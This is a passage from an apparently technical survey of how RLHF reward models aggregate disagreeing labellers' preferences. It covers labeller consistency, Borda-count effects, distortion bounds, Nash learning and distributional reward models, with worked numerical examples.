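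The result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so a better reward model can't get round it. If the right response differs between the two cases, any procedure that uses only anonymous choices will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. (Anonymous choices also can't, in general, reveal the average reward.)

### Asking the same person twice

Wavering and fixed preferences produce different results when the same people choose again. Two different labellers disagree with probability (1 − μ²) / 2. A labeller who answers twice gives two different answers with probability (1 − the mean of m²) / 2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves half the variance of m, so

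persistent disagreement = 2 × (different-labeller disagreement − same-labeller disagreement)

When 70% of answers are A, two randomly chosen labellers disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Persistent disagreement can be measured as twice the difference between this rate and the rate at which labellers contradict themselves when asked again. It is 0 if they contradict themselves 42% of the time, 0.84 if they never do, and 2 × (0.42 − 0.18) = 0.48 if they do so 18% of the time. The 18% case occurs, for example, when three quarters of the labellers choose A nine times out of ten and the rest choose it one time out of ten.

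Only a subset of comparisons needs repeating, but measuring persistent disagreement for any single comparison takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure whether τ is above or below some threshold, and the true value is 0.1 away from it. The worst-case guarantee that Saravanan and colleagues prove would require more than 15,000 pairs of repeated answers to that one comparison. In their simulations, with cases further from the threshold, a few dozen repeated pairs per comparison were enough alongside 512 single labels. Few developers could afford even that many labels. But the formula also holds for averages, so a developer could repeat many comparisons a few times each and learn how much of the disagreement in the whole dataset persists.

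The method assumes that a labeller's second answer doesn't depend on the first. A labeller who remembers the first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes a wavering preference look fixed. Waiting longer between answers reduces this risk but gives labellers time to change their minds, which the formula would count as noise.

### Letting labellers decline to choose

Some labellers have no preference but are forced to choose an answer anyway. Saravanan and colleagues assume that these labellers choose at random, with equal odds. A 70% share for A could then come from 40% who want A and 60% who have no preference, half of whom (30% of all labellers) choose A. If the developer adds a "no preference" button and everyone uses it honestly, 40% will choose A, 60% will press the button and nobody will choose B.

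The five groups of labellers in the table would all produce the same anonymous data, with A chosen 70% of the time and two different labellers disagreeing 42% of the time.

| Labellers | Contradict themselves | Would press "no preference" | Persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 0% | 0 |
| 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0% | 0% | 0.84 |
| 75% pick A nine times in ten, 25% one time in ten | 18% | 0% | 0.48 |
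| 40% always pick A, 60% never have a preference | 30% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Everyone wants A 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 42% | 60% | 0 |

Nobody in the fourth group prefers B, but repeated questions alone would make it look like a divided population, because its persistent disagreement is 0.24. That disagreement comes from the lasting difference between people who care and people who don't. Careless workers would have the same effect, since someone who always clicks at random differs persistently from someone who always reads the outputs. The button alone can't distinguish the fourth group from the fifth, so developers need both methods.

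Saravanan and colleagues suggest a rule for using the results. If many people decline to choose, the developer should ask further questions or let the model abstain. If few decline but disagreement persists, the developer should consider personalising the model. Otherwise, the developer can reasonably treat the disagreement as noise.

A worker in a hurry may not use the button honestly, and someone who does press it may think both outputs are good, both are bad or the two can't be compared. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, separated some of these cases by asking 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the answers were each acceptable to a majority. Choosing a single winner per prompt made the third answer look marginal, with only 14 wins, though a majority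 had accepted it on 73 prompts.

Chua and colleagues argue that several answers can be valid from different cultural or historical viewpoints. For instance, "Malaysia's independence" can mean Malaya's independence in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. The finding that 79% of prompts had more than one majority-accepted answer is weak evidence for this, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. Independent random judgements with that acceptance rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. Still, picking a single winner would have discarded an answer that a majority accepted on 79% of prompts.

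### How consistent labellers are

Researchers seldom check whether labellers give the same answer when they see the same item again. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported such a check. In their own check, sixteen people labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and labelled them again two weeks later.

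On average, people repeated their own earlier label 74.2% of the time and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. The formula for persistent disagreement applies most directly to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a message is offensive. On that question, labellers disagreed with each other 31.7% of the time and with their own earlier answers 25.6% of the time, which gives a persistent disagreement of about 0.12. Labellers disagreed with themselves about four fifths as often as they disagreed with each other.

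Comparisons between outputs might give a different result. The sample was also small, and Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose texts that earlier labellers had disagreed on. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people who disagree have different values.

It also casts some doubt on attempts to work out why people disagree by reading the material. Two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and often disagreed. Their final classification did not predict how consistently people labelled the texts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues agreed more closely about the causes of disagreement in MultiPref, but they had no repeated labels to test their explanations.

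One small test did use comparisons between model outputs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people judged 75 pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases, rising to 74% when they had first called one answer much better and falling to 59% when they had called it slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, since people should change their choice more often when two rewards are close. But each person judged answers to their own queries, so there is no rate of agreement between different labellers to compare with these figures.

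People can be much steadier on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labellers rated how similar two outputs were on a five-point scale. When they saw the same pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, no rating moved by more than a point. Different labellers agreed only modestly with each other, particularly on whether two outputs had the same meaning. This looks more like lasting disagreement than carelessness, though allowing a one-point change is lenient on a five-point scale. Developers therefore can't apply a consistency rate from one task to another.

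### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many inconsistent labels don't express any preference. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

To look for this in preference data, they searched PRISM for pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same participant. In 136 of the 683 pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of these, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One participant scored the same exchange of greetings ("Hello", followed by an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100.

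The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, usually because the exchange contained so little to have a preference about. They attributed another 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like mistakes, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view. The researchers had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how often ratings in PRISM as a whole reflect no real preference.

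Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. Such inconsistency is therefore not pure noise, which would make harm ratings less precise without pushing them up or down. Dropping the least consistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

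Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. Another explanation is that a strict labeller who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, dropping inconsistent labellers would favour strict ones, whether or not they had judged more carefully. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether this filtering produces better reward models. They also found that demographic and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

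### When a consistent answer is still misleading

Asking a worker the same question twice can expose some careless habits. A worker who always picks the output on the left will give contradictory answers if the two outputs are swapped the second time. But a worker who always picks the longer output will look consistent, as will someone who has misunderstood the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of labellers who differ on whether "helpful" means informative, emotionally supportive or practical. If each labeller applies their own meaning reliably, they will keep disagreeing, even if they would have agreed on a clearer question.

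Self-interest is just as hard to detect. If asked about rent caps again next week, the landlord will repeat a truthful answer, and the tenant can repeat a strategic lie. The formula counts that lie as persistent disagreement, as it would a sincere preference for caps. Neither repeated questions nor a "no preference" button can reveal the difference, because both record only what people choose to report.

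A more direct test would vary what the labeller stands to gain, for instance by asking the same question once when the answer will train a model and once when it won't. This test could still miss a lot, because people in Treiman and colleagues' bargaining games kept behaving differently after the training had ended.

Checking for consistency could even increase the influence of people who misreport. Someone who always picks the output more favourable to rent caps can follow a simple rule, while an honest labeller has to weigh each pair of outputs and will sometimes be inconsistent. Suppose 10 out of 100 labellers follow such a rule and never contradict themselves. If the developer drops the 50 least consistent labellers, those 10 will make up a fifth of the pool instead of a tenth.

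## What a single reward learns from people who disagree

Even if a developer removed every careless or strategic answer from the data, the remaining truthful labellers would still want different things. The standard method fits one reward to their pooled comparisons. As a side effect, the loss function determines how that reward resolves their disagreements, and the resulting rule matches neither majority rule nor the average of the labellers' rewards.

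### The Borda rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the pooled fit ranks outputs by their Borda count. This is a voting score that measures how often an option beats the others:

Borda count of A = average, over all other outputs B, of P(a random labeller chooses A over B)

The fitted reward ranks outputs by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of outputs, and a reward model that can assign any value to each output.

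The result follows from how training adjusts the rewards. Training lowers the loss by raising the reward of any output that has won more comparisons than the model predicts and lowering the reward of any that has won fewer. It settles when every output's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher reward always means more predicted wins, so outputs that won more must end up with higher rewards. Only these totals have to match. One number per output is too few to reproduce the result of every pair, so an output can make up for losing to one rival by winning heavily against another.

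*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. If each person compares every pair of colours, each colour appears in ten comparisons, of which red wins seven, blue six and green two. A reward fitted to these choices would put red first, although three of the five people like blue best. That isn't obviously wrong, since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last, but it shows that RLHF doesn't always follow the majority.

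Real reward models only approximate the theorem's conditions. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the result holds for unrestricted reward functions, and that linear ones can't reproduce Borda count. In a small simulation, however, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count rather than the average reward. Their outputs were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an output's reward was its number. From 0.8 upwards, the reward was twice the number half the time and zero otherwise, so the average reward still equalled the number. An output of 0.9 therefore had a higher average reward than an output of 0.79, but won only about 50% of its comparisons, while the output of 0.79 won 89%.

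### A mild majority and a needy minority

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company trains it on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but some of the others need that information to plan for college.

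The paper suggests that 80% of users might be high-income but gives no reward values. If, for example, mentioning the grant lowers the reward by 1 for those 80% and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, then mentioning it raises the average reward by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, high-income students choose the answer without the grant 73% of the time, and low-income students almost never do:

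share choosing omission = 0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−10) ≈ 0.585

The fitted reward gap is log(0.585/0.415), or 0.34 in favour of omission. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time and τ is 0.1, the trained policy will omit the grant about 31 times for every time it mentions it.

The result would be the same if the grant mattered even more. A student who gains 10 already chooses the mention more than 99.99% of the time. If the gain were 1,000, the average reward of a mention would rise to 199.2, but the comparisons would look practically the same. Once a labeller is almost certain to choose an output, wanting it more has almost no effect on the data. A group whose members each prefer an output by 1 will outvote everyone else if it supplies more than about 68% of the comparisons, however much the others care.

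Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, described this effect more generally. They assumed that each person's reward is a weighted sum of an output's features and that the feature differences between compared outputs follow a bell curve. The pooled fit then recovers a weighted average of people's rewards, up to scale. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing the first output of a pair. On a single comparison, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone undecided and about 0.01 for someone 99% sure.

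The formula that Aouad and colleagues derive implies that as someone's preferences get stronger, their weight in the fit shrinks at about the same rate, so their influence levels off instead of vanishing. This is milder than the paper's own conclusion that the fit ignores the people who care most. In the grant example, low-income students still have a fifth of the votes, but they can't use them to express how much the grant is worth to them.

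Whether people with extreme preferences should have more influence is a separate question, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

The pooled fit can go wrong even when majority rule and the average reward agree. In another of their examples, output A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, output B is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and output C is worth 2 to everyone. The average rewards are 6, 2.8 and 2. If people always choose the output they prefer, A beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, so majority rule also ranks A first. But B beats C with 90% of the vote, so B wins 65% of its comparisons overall, while A wins 60%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results gives B a reward about 0.15 higher than A's.

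### What comparisons can't reveal

A better way of fitting the same data would not solve the problem in general. If every user in a second group preferred leaving the grant out by a reward gap of 0.34, that group would also choose omission 58.5% of the time. A developer who sees only anonymous choices between these two answers can't tell the groups apart, but average reward favours mentioning the grant in the first group and omitting it in the second.

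Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from such data. Their proof covers people who always choose the output they prefer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues extended the result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) to any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the reward gap, including Bradley–Terry.

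The proofs apply only to anonymous data. Asking the same people twice, as Saravanan and colleagues suggest, would distinguish the two groups of students. The first group would contradict themselves about 31% of the time and the second about 49%. The first group's rate is lower because the low-income students always give the same answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling preserves the ranking by average reward under some conditions. A labeller's deviation on an output is the difference between their reward for it and the average reward for it. The ranking is preserved if the deviations for different outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. People may then disagree a lot, but they must disagree equally about every output. The grant example breaks this condition. If everyone's reward for the answer without the grant is 0,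 nobody deviates from the average on that answer. On the answer that mentions the grant, 80% of users are 2.2 below the average and 20% are 8.8 above it. The condition will often fail when labellers compare a bland answer with a controversial one.

Aouad and colleagues assume only that deviations from the average are symmetric, with those above it mirroring those below. For every pair of outputs, the majority then prefers the one with the higher average reward. The standard fit can still get the ranking wrong because it matches total wins rather than individual pairs. Their alternative, the sign estimator, picks the reward that predicts as many individual choices as possible. It would not help the low-income students, whose deviations are far from symmetric.

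### The ranking depends on which outputs labellers compare

An output's Borda count, unlike its average reward, depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO ranks outputs by how often they beat the outputs that developers sampled for comparison. A fitted reward model ranks them the same way.

In one of their examples, two equally common types of people give three outputs these rewards:

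| | Output A | Output B | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

B beats A in 50.2% of their comparisons, but A beats C 57% of the time, while B beats C only 52% of the time. This helps A more when C is sampled more often. If the developer samples A and B equally often, increasing C's share of the sampled outputs from 2% to 4% gives A a higher reward than B. The labellers' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting unlimited data would not change the result. The example is delicate because A and B are nearly tied in both cases, but a policy trained with a low τ can turn a tiny reward gap into a large difference in behaviour.

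Pooling can also favour an output that few people strongly want. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of people judging summaries. The first type gives long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third mildly prefers medium summaries, giving them 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either of the others, so they get the highest fitted reward.

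The fitted gap is only about 0.013. If the starting model produces all three lengths equally often and τ is 0.1, the trained policy will produce medium summaries 14% more often than either long or short ones. A policy trained on the average reward would produce long and short summaries each 28 times as often as medium ones. The main problem with the pooled fit in this case is that it almost erases a difference that matters to two thirds of the people.

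Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers used the answers to estimate a reward for each option among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The third option had the highest Borda count, though it was no group's first choice. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, and was the first choice of Republicans and the second of people with no party leaning. Moving 20% of the sampling probability, which sets how often each option appears in comparisons, was enough to change the Borda winner.

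The researchers picked that question as an illustration. Across 1,519 questions, changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases, or 20%, and the top option in 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. These figures rest on the assumption that everyone in a political group has the same rewards, and choosing a survey answer isn't the same as comparing two chatbot outputs. Still, they suggest that a sizeable minority of rankings are sensitive to sampling.

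Sampling matters even more when majority preferences form a cycle. A third of people might prefer A to B to C, another third B to C to A, and the rest C to A to B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, respectively, which is called a Condorcet cycle. No single reward can represent it, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the fitted reward then depends on which pairs are in the dataset. If labellers compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted reward ranks A highest, although most people prefer C to A.

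Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from anonymous language models, fits the same kind of statistical model to its votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (*Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025) point out that its ranking therefore depends on which language models appear together, and that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked ones more often.

### How much average reward can be lost

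Gölz and colleagues also worked out how bad the damage can get. They put everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person chooses A over B with probability

σ(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

The higher β is, the more consistently people choose the output they prefer. The researchers then define a method's distortion, in the limit of unlimited data, as

distortion = worst case, over all populations, of (best achievable average reward / average reward the method delivers)

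A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people could get half the average reward they might have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible outputs. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons contain no information at all. Take β = 5 and suppose that 19.9% of people give one special output a reward of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special output 0 and all the others 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special output over another one, and the majority leans slightly the other way. These effects cancel, so every pair of outputs splits the vote evenly. The special output has an average reward of 0.199 and the others only 0.080, but no method can find it except by guessing.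 Making the majority's preference weaker still, and shrinking the minority to match, pushes the ratio up to 2.53.

If each person supplies two or more comparisons, the bound still holds for any method, including RLHF, that seldom picks an output that loses to every other output. A method that looked for patterns in each person's answers might do better.

The table shows how the bound grows with β and includes the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for RLHF when nothing keeps the policy close to the starting model.

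| β | Someone with the largest possible preference picks that output | No method can guarantee less than | RLHF's distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% of the time | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent labellers make the worst case worse. When people choose less consistently between outputs they value almost equally, their choices reveal how much they care. If they always choose the output they prefer, the comparisons reveal only which one that is. If the students in the grant example were less consistent, choosing as though every reward gap were a fifth of its real size, the mention would win 54% of the comparisons and the fitted reward would put it first.

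For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the unavoidable amount. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so it has the same distortion. Both can do far worse when a penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, as it does in practice. Suppose β is 5 and 97% of people give output C a reward of 1, A 0.2 and B 0. The other 3% give B a reward of 1 and A and C 0. A's average reward is 0.194 and B's is 0.03. If nearly all the comparisons are against C, B wins 3.6% of the time and A wins 3.2%, because the 3% almost always choose B over C. B therefore gets a higher fitted reward than A.

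This does no harm if the policy can produce C, which has the highest reward. But if the starting model almost never produces C, the penalty keeps C rare, and the policy gives nearly all the remaining probability to B rather than A, even though B's average reward is less than a sixth of A's. In a similar example with β = 10, A's average reward is 500 times B's. Gölz and colleagues proved that this loss can grow exponentially with β. The loss has no limit if the developer doesn't draw the two outputs in each pair independently.

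The exponential result applies only when labellers compare outputs very different from those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared outputs match the starting model's, as they roughly do when labellers compare outputs sampled from that model. A developer who applies DPO to a public dataset such as MultiPref, whose outputs came from six language models, is closer to the conditions for the exponential result.

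### Nash learning from human feedback

Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to fitting a reward, achieves the lowest distortion possible. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method in two steps. In the first, developers train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two outputs and predicts the probability that a labeller prefers the first output. Because this model compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one separately, it can represent a Condorcet cycle.

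The second step treats training as a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, each policy produces an output, and a player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison minus the probability of losing it. Developers look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching. Because the game is the same for both players, an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy that is equally close to the starting model.

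Without the requirement to stay close to the starting model, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which assigns a probability to each option instead of picking a single winner. If one option beats every other by majority vote, it gets all the probability. In the cycle with three equal groups, each option gets a third.

The guarantee about average reward follows from the guarantee about winning. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy must lose more than half the time if its average reward is too far below its rival's. When β is 5, the threshold is about 39% of the rival's average, so the equilibrium policy's distortion is at most 2.53, exactly the unavoidable amount. The argument holds however close the policy must stay to the starting model and whichever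 outputs labellers compared, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and Nash learning doesn't correct every mistake that RLHF makes. The table shows both methods applied to the earlier examples, with no limit on how far the policy can move.

| Example | Highest average reward | Highest fitted reward | Nash learning produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| College grant | Mention | Omission | Omission |
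| Output worth 10 to 60% of people | A | B | A |
| Two types of people, three outputs | B | A or B, depending on sampling | B |
| Summaries | Long or short | Medium | Medium |

Nash learning gets the second and third examples right because the output with the highest average reward beats each of the others. It fails on the grant example because omission wins the only comparison. It can even do worse than RLHF on summaries. Medium summaries beat both alternatives with 50.3% of the vote, so with no limit on the policy, Nash learning produces only medium summaries.

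*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* cites an experiment in which a summarisation model trained with Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. That is encouraging, but Nash learning trains models to win comparisons, and a higher win rate doesn't prove a higher average reward. The method is also harder to run, because developers must optimise against an opponent instead of a fixed reward.

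### How often the worst cases occur

The more alarming of these results are hard to reconcile with the very useful chatbots that RLHF has produced. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that the way developers collect comparisons protects them from such failures. They assume that exactly one labeller judges each pair of outputs, which is close to common practice, so each output in a pair receives either 0% or 100% of the recorded votes. They prove that the fitted reward then ranks an output first if it wins all of its recorded comparisons. If all the recorded choices are consistent with a single ranking, the reward reproduces that ranking.

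The proof is sound, but the theorem guarantees less than it seems to, because the "majority" for each pair is whichever single person judged it. If one student compares the two answers about college, there is a 58.5% chance that the data will show a unanimous preference for omitting the grant and a 41.5% chance that they will show a unanimous preference for mentioning it. A real reward model also learns from thousands of similar prompts at once. If each student judges a different prompt where the grant is relevant, the model will still learn from the overall split and favour omitting the grant. The theorem also doesn't cover average reward.

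When a pair has several labels, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing those labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. This makes RLHF follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat. It would fix the colour example, where blue beats both rivals, but it would also treat the 58.5% vote against mentioning the grant as unanimous. Xiao and colleagues also prove that RLHF fails a criterion they introduce to ensure fairness across subgroups.

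Their guarantee of putting the winner first also requires an output that beats all the others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches 1 as the number of labellers grows, and concludes that reward-based training is fragile. But a cycle among some of the outputs need not matter much. If labellers agree on the best answer and their majority preferences form a cycle only among three bad ones, the policy can still learn to give the best answer.

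Tests with realistic preferences have found moderate errors. Aouad and colleagues simulated a panel using artificial personas calibrated to real users. The ranking from a standard fit disagreed with the panel's average reward on 12% of pairs. The sign estimator reduced this to 8%, even though the personas' preferences were not guaranteed to be symmetric.

Shirali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, on comparisons by three simulated types of people, one preferring long conversations, one short and one medium-length. A standard reward model matched the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO on 67.4%. The researchers then repeated the training with labels on which all three types agreed, a procedure that in theory recovers the average reward. The figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%. Pooling people who disagreed therefore accounts for about four percentage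 points of the error in each case, so most of DPO's much larger error must have come from something else.

The theoretical bounds also depend heavily on β, and people may not be consistent enough for the extreme cases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer much better than another preferred it again three days later 74% of the time. Someone who picks their preferred answer 85% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.7, would be about that consistent. If that were the largest gap anyone had, the unavoidable distortion would be 1.23, and RLHF without a penalty could lose at most about a third of the achievable average reward. This is a rough estimate from ten people judging ordinary queries, and β has to cover the strongest preference of anyone in the population, including people who may care much more, such as a low-income student reading about financial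 aid.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion directly, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained a policy that serves everyone from the same mix of coffees, and tested it on the ratings of people left out of training. The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which corresponds to an infinite β, so the theory gives no guarantee in this case. They measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children, by comparing each group's average rating under the policy with the best average that any single mix could have achieved for that group. For Nash learning, the distortion in the worst-off group averaged only 1.28.

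However, even a poor method could do little harm in the coffee experiment. Serving the four coffees at random gave a worst-group distortion of only 1.12, and the experiment limited how far any mix could move from random. Random service was better for the worst-off group than Nash learning, which raised the average rating across all drinkers but lowered the average for several groups.

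## Modelling the spread of preferences without knowing who answered

A standard reward model gives two outputs similar rewards whether labellers are divided over them or everyone thinks they are about equally good. Several research groups have replaced the single reward with a distribution of rewards, so that a model can distinguish an output that everyone finds tolerable from one that some people love and others hate. Their methods can all learn from anonymous choices, though some work best with several labels per comparison and one needs an extra kind of label.

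### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the result about Borda counts, also designed distributional preference learning, which uses ordinary anonymous comparisons. For each output, the network produces a range of possible rewards and their probabilities. These should describe how the output's reward varies between labellers or with any other hidden context.

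In the mean-and-variance version, the range is a bell curve, so the network produces a mean m and a standard deviation s for each output. Predicting a choice amounts to drawing one reward at random from each output's curve and choosing the output with the higher draw:

P(labeller chooses A over B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The loss is −log of the probability of the labeller's choice, as in the standard method. Suppose the mean is 1 for A and 0 for B. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If only A's standard deviation rises to 3, A should win just 63% of the time, with the same gap between the means. An output with a wide spread should sometimes lose to poor outputs and sometimes beat excellent ones, and the network can learn the spread from that pattern.

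The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a fixed list of evenly spaced rewards, and the network gives each output a probability for every reward on the list. The predicted chance that A wins is the chance that a reward drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's, with ties counting as half. This version can represent two opposed groups of labellers, with one peak at a high reward and another at a low one.

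Neither version's spread should vanish as the data grow, because it represents disagreement rather than a shortage of data. To summarise how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the share of variance explained:

r² = variance of the means across outputs / (variance of the means across outputs + average variance within an output)

An r² of 1 means that each output has a single reward. The lower the r², the more the rewards depend on something that isn't in the model's input.

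### A test with two sets of instructions

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, labellers had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. Pooling the two halves makes the instruction behind each choice hidden context.

The method detected the mixture, as r² was lower on the combined data than on either dataset alone. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. With the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A single r² value is not informative without a comparison, because the two versions differ by 0.26 on the same helpfulness data, so a developer who found an r² of 0.6 in a new dataset would not know whether to worry.

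The researchers then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt had one safe and one unsafe answer, and they counted how often a reward model gave the unsafe answer the higher reward. For harmless prompts, they measured how often it gave the higher reward to the answer that labellers judged more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the unsafe answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
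|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks when outputs were ranked by their mean scores. The improvement came from cautious scoring, which ranks outputs by the 1st percentile of their score distributions. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The unsafe answer had the higher mean, probably because it was more helpful, but it also had a wider spread, because the two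 sets of instructions lead to opposite judgements of such answers. For example, an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33, so it ranks below a refusal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which scores −0.70.

This is good evidence that a reward model can find a large, hidden conflict in its training data. It is weaker evidence about disagreement between people, since the conflict came from two sets of instructions that split the data in half. The researchers also tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

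When the disagreement is between people, cautious scoring can reject an output that is better on average. In the college example, even a categorical model that recovered every reward perfectly would give a cautious score of −1 to mentioning the grant, which is its value to high-income students, and 0 to leaving it out. The rule lets any group larger than 1% of the labellers veto an output by rating it very low, whether or not they are sincere. Scoring by the mean would rank mentioning the grant higher, but only if the model had the right distribution, which anonymous choices can't guarantee.

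### Which views go together

Suppose half of the labellers give outputs A and B a reward of 1 and output C a reward of 0, while the other half do the opposite. All three outputs then have the same distribution of rewards. Giving people A and then B pleases the same half twice, whereas giving them A and then C pleases everyone once. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* that a model with a separate distribution for each output can't tell these sequences apart. They accept that this matters little when a chatbot gives a single answer and the developer only wants to know how risky it is. It matters more for a robot or an assistant that makes a series of decisions affecting the same people.

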